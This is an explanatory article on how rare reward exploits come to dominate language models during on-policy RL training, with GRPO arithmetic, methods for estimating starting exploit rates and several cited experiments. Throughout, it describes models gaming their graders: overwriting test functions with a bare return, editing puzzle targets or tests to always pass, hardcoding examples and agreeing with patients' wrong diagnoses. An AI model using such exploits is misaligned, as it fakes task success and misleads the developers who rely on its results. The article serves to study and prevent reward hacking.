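# How rare reward exploits take over a policy in on-policy reinforcement learning

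## How one rare exploit comes to fill a training run

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a prompt several times, a grader scores each answer, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the grader is usually a program, such as a set of unit tests that runs the model's code and checks the output. These programs have flaws, and some answers earn reward by using them. An *exploit* is a kind of answer that earns reward without doing the intended task, while an *honest solution* earns reward by doing it. Researchers call the use of exploits reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists cases from the training of leading commercial models, including flattery of the user and code that overrides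 or bypasses its evaluator.

In reinforcement learning, an exploit that starts out in one answer in a thousand can spread to most of the model's answers within a hundred or so updates. An exploit that rare would be mostly harmless in a fixed body of training text. The controlled experiments that track this process closely date mostly from 2025 and 2026 and use small open models, so it is uncertain how well their numbers apply to large commercial runs.

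### The overwrite-tests run

The clearest example comes from a coding environment in which Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Before training, the model solved about 20% of them.

Each prompt contained the problem and some starter code. Its only remark about grading was that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". If an answer defined its own `run_tests()`, that definition replaced the grader's, so the model's tests ran instead of the real ones. The prompt gave no hint that this was possible. An answer earned 3.0 for passing whichever tests ran and 0.5 for compiling, so a correct honest solution and a successful overwrite both earned 3.5. The researchers added no bonus for the exploit and did no preliminary training to encourage it.

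An answer counted as a hack when its code passed its own `run_tests()` but failed the real tests. Some of these functions consisted of a bare `return`, some checked only the examples in the problem statement, and some printed results where a real test would have raised an error.

The researchers first ran the experiment in late 2025, for 200 training steps of 256 answers each. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers, or roughly once every four or five steps at that batch size. After about 80 to 100 steps it was hacking regularly. At the end of training it hacked in about 79% of its answers to evaluation problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. The evaluation prompts used other function names, such as `verify_answer`, so the model had learned more than to write the string `run_tests`. In control runs on an environment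 without the flaw, the hacking rate stayed near 0%.

The overwrite gained nothing in the 14%, since the code in those answers would have passed the real tests. The model was adding the exploit to nearly everything it wrote, no longer only where it was stuck. Late in some runs the share of these correct answers fell while the share of plain hacks kept rising, which suggests that the model was gradually ceasing to attempt real solutions.

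The result has held up. Wong and colleagues (2026) trained for 400 steps with ten different random seeds, and all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems ended with more hacks than correct answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, reran the environment independently, and by step 80, 24.2% of answers were hacks. They then trained for 40 more steps at a quarter of the original learning rate, and hacks averaged 53.4% of answers over the last ten steps. The pattern also appears outside LeetCode. In Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle where the model can alter the target number in its own solution file, Li and colleagues found that about a quarter of answers were hacks after 32 steps. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also reports a high rate of hacking in its test environments by the end of standard training.

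### What happens in one training step

A *rollout* is one complete answer that the model produces during training. In the overwrite runs, each step began with 16 prompts, and the model sampled 16 rollouts for each. The rollouts for one prompt in one step form a *group*. The grader gave each rollout a reward, and the trainer subtracted the group's average reward from it to get the rollout's *advantage*. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated model. This training is *on-policy*, meaning that it uses only rollouts from the current or very nearly current version of the model.

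These runs used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the estimate (*Multi-Reward Hacking*, 2026). A rollout with reward r, in a group with mean m and standard deviation s, has advantage (r − m)/s. Dividing by s changes the size of the advantage, and a worked example can leave it out.

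Take a problem that the model cannot yet solve. Fifteen of the 16 rollouts compile and fail, earning 0.5 each. One overwrites the tests and earns 3.5. The rewards add up to 11, so the group's average is 0.6875. The exploit's advantage is 3.5 − 0.6875, or about +2.81, and each failure's is 0.5 − 0.6875, or about −0.19. The update therefore pushes hard toward one rollout, the exploit, and nudges fifteen others gently down. (With the division by the standard deviation, here 0.75, the figures become +3.75 and −0.25.)

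Without the exploit, all 16 rollouts would have earned 0.5 and every advantage would have been zero. A group whose rollouts all get the same reward is a *silent group*, and it contributes nothing to the direction of the update. On problems beyond the model's ability, a lone exploit may be the only thing that gives a group nonzero advantages, with no honest solution to share the credit.

### The feedback loop

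Suppose the update has done its work and, some steps later, a similar group contains four exploits. The average rises to 1.25 and each exploit has an advantage of +2.25, a little less than the lone one had. But there are now four of them. The same sum for other numbers of exploits, always with failures at 0.5 in the remaining places, gives this:

| Exploits among 16 rollouts | Group average | Advantage of each exploit | Sum over the exploits |
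|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | +2.81 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 1.25 | +2.25 | 9.00 |
| 8 | 2.00 | +1.50 | 12.00 |
| 12 | 2.75 | +0.75 | 9.00 |
| 16 | 3.50 | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcing exploit rollouts makes them more frequent, which in turn brings more reinforcement. The total push toward the exploit grows until half the group is exploiting, then shrinks because fewer failures are left to beat. When all 16 rollouts exploit the grader, as in the bottom row, the group again produces no update, and the rewards don't push the model back toward honest solutions. An honest solution in such a group would not help, since it too would earn 3.5. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when a policy has lost its variety, identical rollouts earn identical rewards, so the advantages vanish and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

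The loop also has to spread from one problem to another. At 16 prompts a step, the first 100 steps draw 1,600 prompts from a set of 992, so the model had trained on each problem only once or twice by the time it was hacking regularly. The exploit therefore cannot have spread through repetition on the same problems. It probably transfers well because the few lines that overwrite `run_tests()` are the same for every exercise, whereas the solution to one exercise is of limited use on the next. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) simulates these runs with an explicit term for this transfer, in which reinforcing a hack on one prompt raises the chance of hacks on others.

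Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a version of the loop for an idealised trainer that follows the exact gradient of a flawed reward. One part of the pressure toward exploits grows with their share of the rewarded answers, if everything else stays fixed. The other part can push toward exploits or away from them. It pushes away, and can reverse their growth, if whatever separates correct answers from rejected ones also separates correct answers from exploits. The loop is therefore a strong tendency that a run can still escape.

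Training on a fixed dataset has no such loop. If 100 of the 100,000 example answers in a dataset contain an exploit, the share stays at one in a thousand on every pass through the data. Supervised training pulls the model's output toward the frequencies in the data, so a model that learned the set perfectly would produce the exploit about once in a thousand answers. A developer can also search the set before training and delete those 100 answers. In on-policy training the model generates its own data, as Jang and colleagues stress, so the data for step 100 does not exist at step 0. Reinforcement learning can also amplify hacks that a model picked up in earlier fine-tuning, as in work that Moya and colleagues cite.

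### What a takeover needs

*Takeover* is the point at which the exploit appears in more than half of the rollouts on prompts where it is available. For this to happen, the model must sample a successful exploit, the exploit must score above its group's average, and nothing must outcompete or suppress it.

Training can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never samples, even if the exploit would earn full reward. If the policy samples it once, training reinforces it once, and later updates may undo the effect.

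An exploit can spread without being the best answer available, because it only has to score above the group average. Wong and colleagues also built a medical chat environment in which a patient's question ends with a suggested diagnosis. Agreeing with the reference physician earned 1.0, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5. The model still learned to agree with the patient. On the standard training questions, the untrained model was right about a quarter of the time. In a group of 16 with four correct answers, one exploit and eleven errors that earn zero, the average reward is 0.28, well below the exploit's 0.5. A single exploit would fall below the average only if eight or more of the 16 answers were correct.

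Honest solutions can thus slow or prevent the spread of an exploit. In the coding environment, where honest solutions and hacks earned the same reward, Wong and colleagues swapped in easier problems, of which the untrained model could solve about 49%. Six of ten runs then switched to hacking, compared with all ten on the standard set, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average. The same team also tried to suppress the exploit directly, either by penalizing rollouts that a monitor flagged or by filtering them out. Another method is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the model for moving its distribution of answers away from that of a fixed reference model. A weight called beta sets the strength of the penalty.

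### The questions to settle before a run

Across 325 runs, 305 of them in the overwrite environment, Deng and colleagues found that an exploit's frequency before training does not by itself determine when it takes over. A model with a higher initial rate of hacking sometimes took longer to reach takeover, which they call "onset". The same starting model reached onset at quite different times when they changed the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts or the learning rate, and the timing also varied between repeated runs of a single recipe. Someone planning a run therefore has several questions to answer, and it helps to take them in order because a reassuring early answer can make the later ones less pressing.

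1. How often does the untrained model already hit the exploit? This is the *starting rate*, written p0: the share of rollouts that contain a successful exploit before reinforcement learning begins. The 0.09% in the overwrite runs included failed attempts, so the true p0 there was at most that.
2. Will the planned numbers of prompts, rollouts and steps let the exploit succeed often enough to matter? The unit to count is the *successful group*, in which at least one rollout uses the exploit and earns reward for it.
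3. Once it has begun to succeed, how fast will it spread? The *onset* is the training step at which its share begins to rise steadily, and the steps between onset and takeover are the time available to notice and react.
4. Can honest solutions compete? That depends on how many of the problems the model can already solve, and on how quickly it learns to solve the rest.
5. How will the trainer turn rewards into advantages? The group size and the division by the standard deviation both change how hard a lone exploit pushes.
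6. How strong should the KL penalty be, given that it resists the learning of honest solutions as well?
7. What sign should stop the run, and what should the team correct before starting it again?

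## Measuring how often the untrained model hits the exploit

### Counting exploits in ordinary samples

The simplest way to find the starting rate is to run the model on the training prompts before reinforcement learning begins, grade the answers, and count those that earn reward through the exploit. Four such answers in 5,000 rollouts give an estimate of 0.08%. The sample should use the training run's exact prompts and sampling temperature, because both affect how often rare answers appear.

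In the overwrite environment, Deng and colleagues labelled three kinds of rollout as hacks: successful overwrites, failed attempts, and correct solutions that came with a `run_tests()` too weak to catch errors. Only the successful overwrites belong in p0. It helps to count the correct solutions with weak tests separately, because they also earn full reward, so training reinforces overwriting through them too. The same team built a second environment, Lazy, in which the prompt shows a few example tests and an answer can earn full reward by passing only those. Ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were fairly common. Clear hardcoding of the example answers was much rarer, but hardcoding took over. Counting the two together would have given a high starting rate for the wrong behaviour.

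A sample of rollouts from the untrained model often contains no exploits. If each rollout hits the exploit with probability p, the chance of no hits in n rollouts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. If there are no hits in n rollouts, the rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% or higher takes about 3,000 rollouts without a hit.

Such a bound can sound more comforting than it is, because the run itself draws so many rollouts. Each of the first overwrite runs drew 51,200. This is what a clean sample would leave open for a run of that size, if the rate stayed at its starting level throughout:

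| Clean rollouts before the run | Highest rate still plausible | Exploits at that rate in 51,200 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 512 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 51 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 153,600 | 0.002% | 1 |

To be confident that the expected number of exploits in a run is below one, a team needs an exploit-free sample three times as large as the run. Finding no exploits in a few hundred rollouts is very weak evidence that the run will have none. At the overwrite's rate of 0.09%, a sample of 1,000 rollouts would contain no exploits about 41% of the time.

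The bound also assumes that the sample covers the same mix of prompts as the run. If the exploit occurs on 1% of prompts, in a tenth of the answers to each, its average rate is 0.1%. A team that uses its 3,000 rollouts to sample 100 answers to each of 30 prompts has a 74% chance of picking no prompts on which the exploit occurs. If it samples three answers to each of 1,000 prompts instead, and the exploit occurs on 10 of them, it has about a 4% chance of missing the exploit.

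Rates of other rare behaviours can vary widely between prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to safety-trained chat models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the estimated compliance rate from about one in a million to 19%.

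Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of the 992 overwrite problems, which gave them the separate exploit rate for each problem that their simulator needs. The total was a little over a million rollouts, about twenty times as many as a 200-step run would draw, though sampling alone takes less compute than training because there are no weight updates. Even if none of a problem's 1,024 rollouts hits the exploit, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the simulator replaces a measured zero with a small positive number.

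An exploit with a low measured rate can still take over during training. In the experiments behind Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and in 47.7% after 100 steps. The published starting rates for all six words in that experiment are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers sampled 640 stories and that only one mentioned Tuesday. One hit in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%. With ten hits, the estimate is good to within roughly a third either way, and with a hundred, to within roughly a tenth.

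### Importance sampling for rarer exploits

By that guide, an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 answers needs about a million samples, which is also the figure that Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, give. *Importance sampling* gets there with fewer. It draws answers from a second model, the *proposal*, which produces the exploit often, and then corrects for having used the wrong model. Each exploit counts for less than one, according to how much more probable the proposal made it:

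estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of answers drawn from the proposal, and the sum runs over all of them. The term h(x) is 1 if answer x contains the exploit and 0 if it doesn't. The original model writes x with probability p(x), and the proposal writes it with probability q(x). The method therefore requires computing both probabilities for a given answer. The proposal must also have some chance of writing every exploit that the original model might write.

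Suppose a model overwrites its tests with one of two fixed texts. It writes a bare `return` in 8 of 100,000 answers and a function that only prints in 2 of 100,000, so the true rate is 0.01%. A hundred ordinary samples would almost always contain neither. If we instead draw 100 answers from a proposal that writes each text 40% of the time, about 40 will contain the bare `return`, each with a weight of 0.00008/0.4 = 0.0002, and about 40 will contain the printing function, each with a weight of 0.00002/0.4 = 0.00005. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives about 0.0001, the true rate.

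The estimate is much less reliable with a worse proposal. Suppose the proposal writes the printing function 40% of the time but the bare `return` only once in 10,000 answers. In 99 experiments out of 100, the `return` never appears and the estimate is 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining one, it appears with a weight of 0.8 and the estimate jumps to about 0.008, eighty times the true value. The method is still exactly right when averaged over enough repetitions, but any single estimate is wrong and nearly always too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage.

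Most research looks for proposals that avoid this problem. Angell and colleagues shift the original model's internal activations toward unsafe answers, then blend the result with the original model to keep the two close. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model toward the rare event and restrain it whenever the sample weights become unstable. They tested this in the small model GPT-2 on events with known probabilities below one in ten million, and 95% of their estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Each estimate used only 128 samples after training. Liu and colleagues use no second model. They pause a batch of half-written answers at intervals, copy those whose internal activations look promising, drop some of the others, and adjust the sample weights so that the total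 stays the same.

These tests covered events such as harmful replies or the appearance of particular words. A reward exploit is harder to target because it is a whole working program that the model can write in many ways.

### EleutherAI's test on coding exploits

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tried importance sampling on such exploits. Each of its coding problems came with a grader vulnerable to one of 26 kinds of exploit, and with a hint that gave the model enough information to use that exploit. For example, one grader skips all its tests if the program contains a particular string. Another decides whether the program passes by calling a checking function that the program itself supplies.

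The researchers wanted to estimate the exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints along the way. They did not use reinforcement learning, partly because fine-tuning was cheaper and more predictable and partly because of software trouble. The exploit rate therefore rose through imitation, without the feedback loop of an on-policy run. The researchers measured it on different kinds of exploit from those in the training examples.

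A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. EleutherAI assumed that a rare exploit most likely begins with some thinking about how to exploit the grader, and its method, *reasoning interpolation*, generates openings of that kind. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor, on problems paired with exploitative solutions and no reasoning. When they then let the donor reason before answering, about 34% of its answers still exploited the grader, and the reasoning in those answers generally stated the intention to do so. They pasted the first few words of this reasoning into the subject model's reasoning, let the subject finish, and checked whether the result was an exploit. They weighted each exploit by the probability of the pasted words under the subject model divided by their probability under the donor.

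The donor's reasoning was a better opening than the alternatives. Because the fine-tuning never touched its reasoning directly, the donor still wrote much as the subject would. Openings of 100 words from the donor led the earliest checkpoint to exploit the grader 18.6% of the time, against 0.9% for openings that Claude wrote to order, and the subject model also assigned them a much higher probability. The estimates were poor all the same. EleutherAI compared them with rates that it measured by direct sampling, using 64 answers per problem at the early checkpoints:

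| Checkpoint (training step) | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first checkpoint the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. A run of 51,200 rollouts would contain about 15 exploits at the measured rate and essentially none at the estimated rate. The measured rate is uncertain because it comes from two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but it could be off by a factor of several at most. The estimates also changed by a factor of up to 17,000 between consecutive checkpoints, because each early estimate depended on one to ten successes with very different weights. From checkpoint 76 onward the estimates were within a factor of four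 of the measured rate, but they were above 1, which is impossible for a probability. By then a few dozen ordinary samples would have been enough to measure the rate directly.

The failure occurred because the donor's openings all stated an intention to exploit, while most early exploits arose without one. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the exploits it found by direct sampling for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 6, the reasoning behind three of the four exploits contained no such word. At checkpoint 15, this was true of 35 of 56 exploits, and by checkpoint 44 the share had dropped to about one in six. Early on, the model mostly reasoned about the problem in an ordinary way and happened to write code that fooled the grader. The exploits looked deliberate only later.

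A keyword search through the untrained model's reasoning will therefore miss most of the exploits, so it is better to judge each answer by its result. EleutherAI ran every solution through both the vulnerable grader and a secure one, which identifies answers that pass the first and fail the second, regardless of the reasoning.

The estimates did better as a predictor. The researchers fitted a trend to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed 10% of answers. Every kind that exceeded 10% had a steeper trend than every kind that didn't. With openings written by Claude, the same test did no better than chance. There were only 16 cases, however, six that exceeded 10% and ten that didn't, and eight of the ten came from control models trained on unrelated data. EleutherAI points out that telling a model trained on exploits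 from one trained on something else is far easier than predicting what will happen within one reinforcement learning run.

### What raises the starting rate

How often the untrained model exploits a loophole depends partly on the prompt. *Steering RL Training*, the researchers' first write-up, describes two other loopholes they tried before settling on the overwrite. In both, the prompt contained the test function, and the model had to copy it out and could alter it while copying. The untrained model already exploited both at a measurable rate. It almost never overwrote a function that the prompt only named, which is partly why the team chose that loophole.

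The results also depend on the model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI's earlier report on the same project, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS models extended hacking to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

Training data from earlier stages can matter more than either, and the best evidence for this comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which gives models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. One file holds a set of numbers, a target, and a blank for an expression that reaches the target. The other holds the test. The model can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to something it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always returns True. An answer counts as a hack if the test passes but the original puzzle remains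 unsolved.

The researchers first trained eight off-the-shelf models with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle.

Then they fine-tuned the models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which is a common step before reinforcement learning. They collected 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter checked only the test result. After this fine-tuning the models still hacked at a rate close to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had resisted before, ended up hacking in over 96% of its answers. But Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

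When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout. Fewer than 200 examples made the difference, even though the model's hacking rate looked close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning in both cases. Rates of one in a thousand and one in a million both look like zero on a training curve, and telling them apart takes thousands of samples.

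Khalifa and colleagues also varied the proportion of hacks directly, keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and making 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. In all three small models they tested, hacking began earliest with 10% or 20% and latest with 5%. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking in about 80% of answers at every proportion, so only the timing differed. Qwen2.5-3B ended up hacking in about 19% of answers with the lowest proportion and between 45% and 52% with the higher ones. The proportion seems to matter more than the number of hacks. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% when fine-tuned on almost 200 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but reached about 80% with 100 hacks among 2,000, though the two experiments may also have differed in how long the fine-tuning lasted.

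A team trying to measure how often a model uses an exploit can easily measure whether the model knows about it instead. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned four open models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The documents described three ways of cheating a coding test, one of which is to end the program with a success code before any test runs. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers asked the models general questions about reward hacking. The fine-tuned models mentioned the specific hacks in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the same models without the documents.

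They then gave the models coding problems on which those hacks would work. With no hint in the prompt, the fine-tuned models used the hacks extremely rarely, and the original models never did. Mild encouragement in the prompt raised the rate. When the prompt fully described the hacks, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS models tried them more often than the original models did, but the fine-tuned Olmo models generally did not. Estimating the starting rate by quizzing the model would have given far too high a figure. The low rate was still enough for both Olmo models to learn to hack in the reinforcement learning that followed.

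### Exploits that nobody thought to count

The rates so far are all for exploits that somebody had already described. If a check finds no exploits in 3,000 rollouts, that bounds the rate of only the exploits it can recognise. EleutherAI notes the same limit for its own method. Even a precise estimate for one class of exploit can leave out a more probable one.

Countdown-Code shows that a measurement can miss every hack if it checks for only one kind. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost exclusively by rewriting the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained without that step, hacked in 60% of its answers, always by changing the target instead. A team that looked only for edits to the test file would have measured a hacking rate of zero for the 3B model.

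A stricter grader reduces the problem because it checks results, so nobody has to identify the exploit in advance. Countdown-Code has one built in, as the original puzzle is easy to check. A team that can't run a strict grader throughout training may still be able to use one, or a human reader, on a few thousand rollouts beforehand. However, an answer that passes the weak grader and fails the strict one may be an ordinary mistake. When Khalifa and colleagues moved from the puzzle to ordinary coding benchmarks, they had to use another model to separate exploits from such mistakes, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human annotators. The strict grader can also have flaws, and an exploit that passes both graders will count as a legitimate solution in the sample and again in the run.

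## Estimating whether the run will see the exploit succeed often enough

Whether a starting rate of 0.09% is dangerous depends on the size of the run. Only groups with at least one success push the model toward the exploit, so the useful quantity is the expected number of these groups. A team can calculate it before training from the starting rate and the planned numbers of prompts, rollouts and steps.

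### Counting successful groups

If each rollout succeeds through the exploit with probability p0, all G rollouts in a group fail to do so with probability (1 − p0)^G. The chance that a group contains at least one winning exploit is the remainder, and multiplying it by the number of groups gives the count:

expected successful groups = steps × prompts per step × (1 − (1 − p0)^G)

In the overwrite-tests run, p0 was 0.09% and G was 16, so each group had a 1.43% chance of containing the exploit. With 16 prompts a step, the expected number of groups containing it is about one every four steps, or about 46 over the 3,200 groups of a 200-step run. By step 90, in the middle of the period when hacking became regular, the expected total is about 21 such groups.

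The first success takes far fewer rollouts. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (Qiao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard results for a fixed policy: the first success takes 1/p0 rollouts on average, and ln(1/δ)/p0 rollouts give a probability 1 − δ of seeing at least one. At p0 = 0.09%, the average is about 1,100 rollouts, or a little over four steps, and a 95% chance takes about 3,300 rollouts, or 13 steps. The model in the overwrite runs had therefore almost certainly hit the exploit long before step 80. Most of the delay came from the slow build-up after the first few successes.

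The figure of 46 is a rough estimate. It is inflated because the 0.09% includes failed attempts to overwrite the tests, which earned no more than an ordinary wrong answer. If only half of the attempts worked, the count falls to 23 for the whole run and about 10 by step 90. The estimate also holds the rate at its starting level, which makes it too low, since each success makes the next one slightly more likely.

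The formula also assumes that the exploit is equally likely on every prompt. Suppose that it instead occurs on only 1% of prompts, in a tenth of the answers to each, so that the average rate is still 0.1%. The successes then fall together in a few groups, and a group with five winners counts once. For a run of 51,200 rollouts, the two cases compare like this:

| Group size | Groups in the run | Successful groups, exploit equally likely everywhere | Successful groups, exploit on 1% of prompts |
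|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,800 | 51 | 44 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 51 | 26 |
| 64 | 800 | 50 | 8 |
| 256 | 200 | 45 | 2 |

When the exploit is rare on every prompt, the group size hardly matters, and the count is close to the number of rollouts times p0. When a few prompts account for most of the successes, large groups lower the count because several successes land in the same group. A team that has measured a separate rate for each prompt should compute the chance for each prompt and add the chances to get the count.

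### A test of the count in a puzzle world

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this count predicts the outcome of a run. In its text puzzle, the agent has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest using one of two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. On some chests the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt produces the same message in either case. If one lock in twenty has changed, the chance that the agent is facing a changed lock rises to 21% after one failure with the key and 57% after two. The hammer becomes the better choice at about 44%, so a good player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

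The researchers wrote nine million such games and trained small language models on them from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters. This let them set how rare the right behaviour was. Across this experiment's corpora, the rate at which the player switched after two failures ranged from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. They trained the models with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. Before each run, they computed the chance that the starting model would switch in time and win an attempt, and used it to calculate the expected number of successful groups.

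The experiment included 400 such runs. A run counted as having taken off if the model learned to switch on more than half of nine test rules. One run in ten took off with about 10 expected successful groups, half with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80.

Of the 210 runs that varied the rarity of the switch, 138 learned it for none of the nine rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some but not all. A general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails spread across the rules. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule during training, but its probability of switching to the hammer on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points.

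Counting attempts or distinct problems predicted the outcomes less well. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, group sizes of 4 and 16 each produced nine take-offs in ten runs, a group size of 64 produced three, and a group size of 256 produced one. Only about one problem in twenty had a changed lock, so the last column of the table above applies, where larger groups put more of the winning attempts in the same group.

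Repeating problems also made the exploit more likely to take off. With 400 problems in groups of 256, the exploit took off in 1 of 10 runs when the model saw each problem once and in all 10 when it saw each eight times. Each repeat forms a new group with a new chance of a win, but repeats helped more than the count predicts. With the number of groups held fixed, the exploit took off in 6 of 10 runs when the model saw each problem once, 8 when it saw each eight times, and 10 when it saw each 32 times. The count predicted about 6 in all three cases.

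A run that looks clean may simply have been too short. When the corpus showed the switch in at most one decision in 232, none of 90 runs learned it in 200 steps. At the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs took off when given four or eight times the budget, against a prediction of 15.1. Of 30 runs that had failed to take off, 21 did so when trained for 1,400 more steps. Restarting from the untrained model made the switch less likely to take off because it discarded partial progress. When the total budget was split among one, two, four and eight fresh starts, 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 seeds, respectively, took off at least once.

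The threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to this puzzle and this training recipe. In a further set of 910 runs, which included a baseline recipe and twelve variations on it, the number of successful groups was always a better predictor than the alternatives, but the threshold changed. With a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer, runs needed two to three times as many successful groups. A strong KL penalty or dividing by the group's standard deviation raised the threshold by about half. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 and 85 million parameters. The fitted curve failed to predict results for recipes outside the range it was fitted to.

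Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied a behaviour that they wanted the model to learn, and did not discuss exploits. Their reasoning also applies to exploits because training distinguishes responses only by their rewards. An exploit that the grader accepts gets the same positive advantage as a correct solution with the same score, and a group that doesn't contain the exploit does nothing to reinforce it. Like the switch, the overwrite is a single habit that works on almost every problem.

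The threshold may well be different for Qwen3-4B, though. The largest model in the puzzle study was nearly fifty times smaller, and the one large pretrained model the researchers tried, OLMo-3-7B, played too badly to train on the game. An exploit may also have to compete with honest solutions to the same prompt. The overwrite runs suggest a threshold below 35, because all the runs the researchers first observed were hacking regularly by about step 100, by which point the starting rate would predict at most 23 successful groups.

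When the count is near the threshold, takeover depends largely on chance, so a small pilot can easily mislead. If one run in five would end in takeover, three pilot runs would show no takeover about half the time. A pilot shorter than the real run gives even less assurance because its count is smaller.

### What happens to an exploit that the model rarely samples

The count assumes that an exploit stays at its starting rate until training reinforces it, but the exploit can become rarer before then. Probabilities add up to one, so when training makes some answers more likely, others become less likely. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and overwrites the tests 0.09% of the time. If training raises the honest share to 60% and everything else shrinks in proportion, the exploit's share falls to about 0.045%, which also halves the number of successful groups per step.

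This happened in the puzzle world runs where the switch was too rare to take off. Training cut the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the usual tool kept succeeding and so became more likely.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same effect for correct but unusual solutions to mathematics problems. It uses a simplified model of one update, in which the policy chooses among a fixed list of answers. The update lowers the score of each answer that the group did not sample, in proportion to that answer's probability and the average reward of the batch. The rewarded answers gain probability at the expense of the rest. The total probability of correct answers can therefore rise while the probability of the unsampled correct ones falls.

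They also derived how often this happens. Let μ be the chance that a rollout earns reward in any way, and τ the chance that it does so in one particular rare way. A group of N rollouts contains both winners and losers, but no example of the rare way, with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For a prompt with μ = 20% and an exploit with τ = 0.09%, the chance that a group reinforces honest solutions and leaves the exploit out is about 32% for groups of 2, 83% for 8, 96% for 16, 97% for 32 and 79% for 256. Very small groups often have no effect because all their rollouts fail, and very large ones are more likely to include the exploit. At the group sizes people usually choose, nearly every update on such a prompt reinforces only honest solutions.

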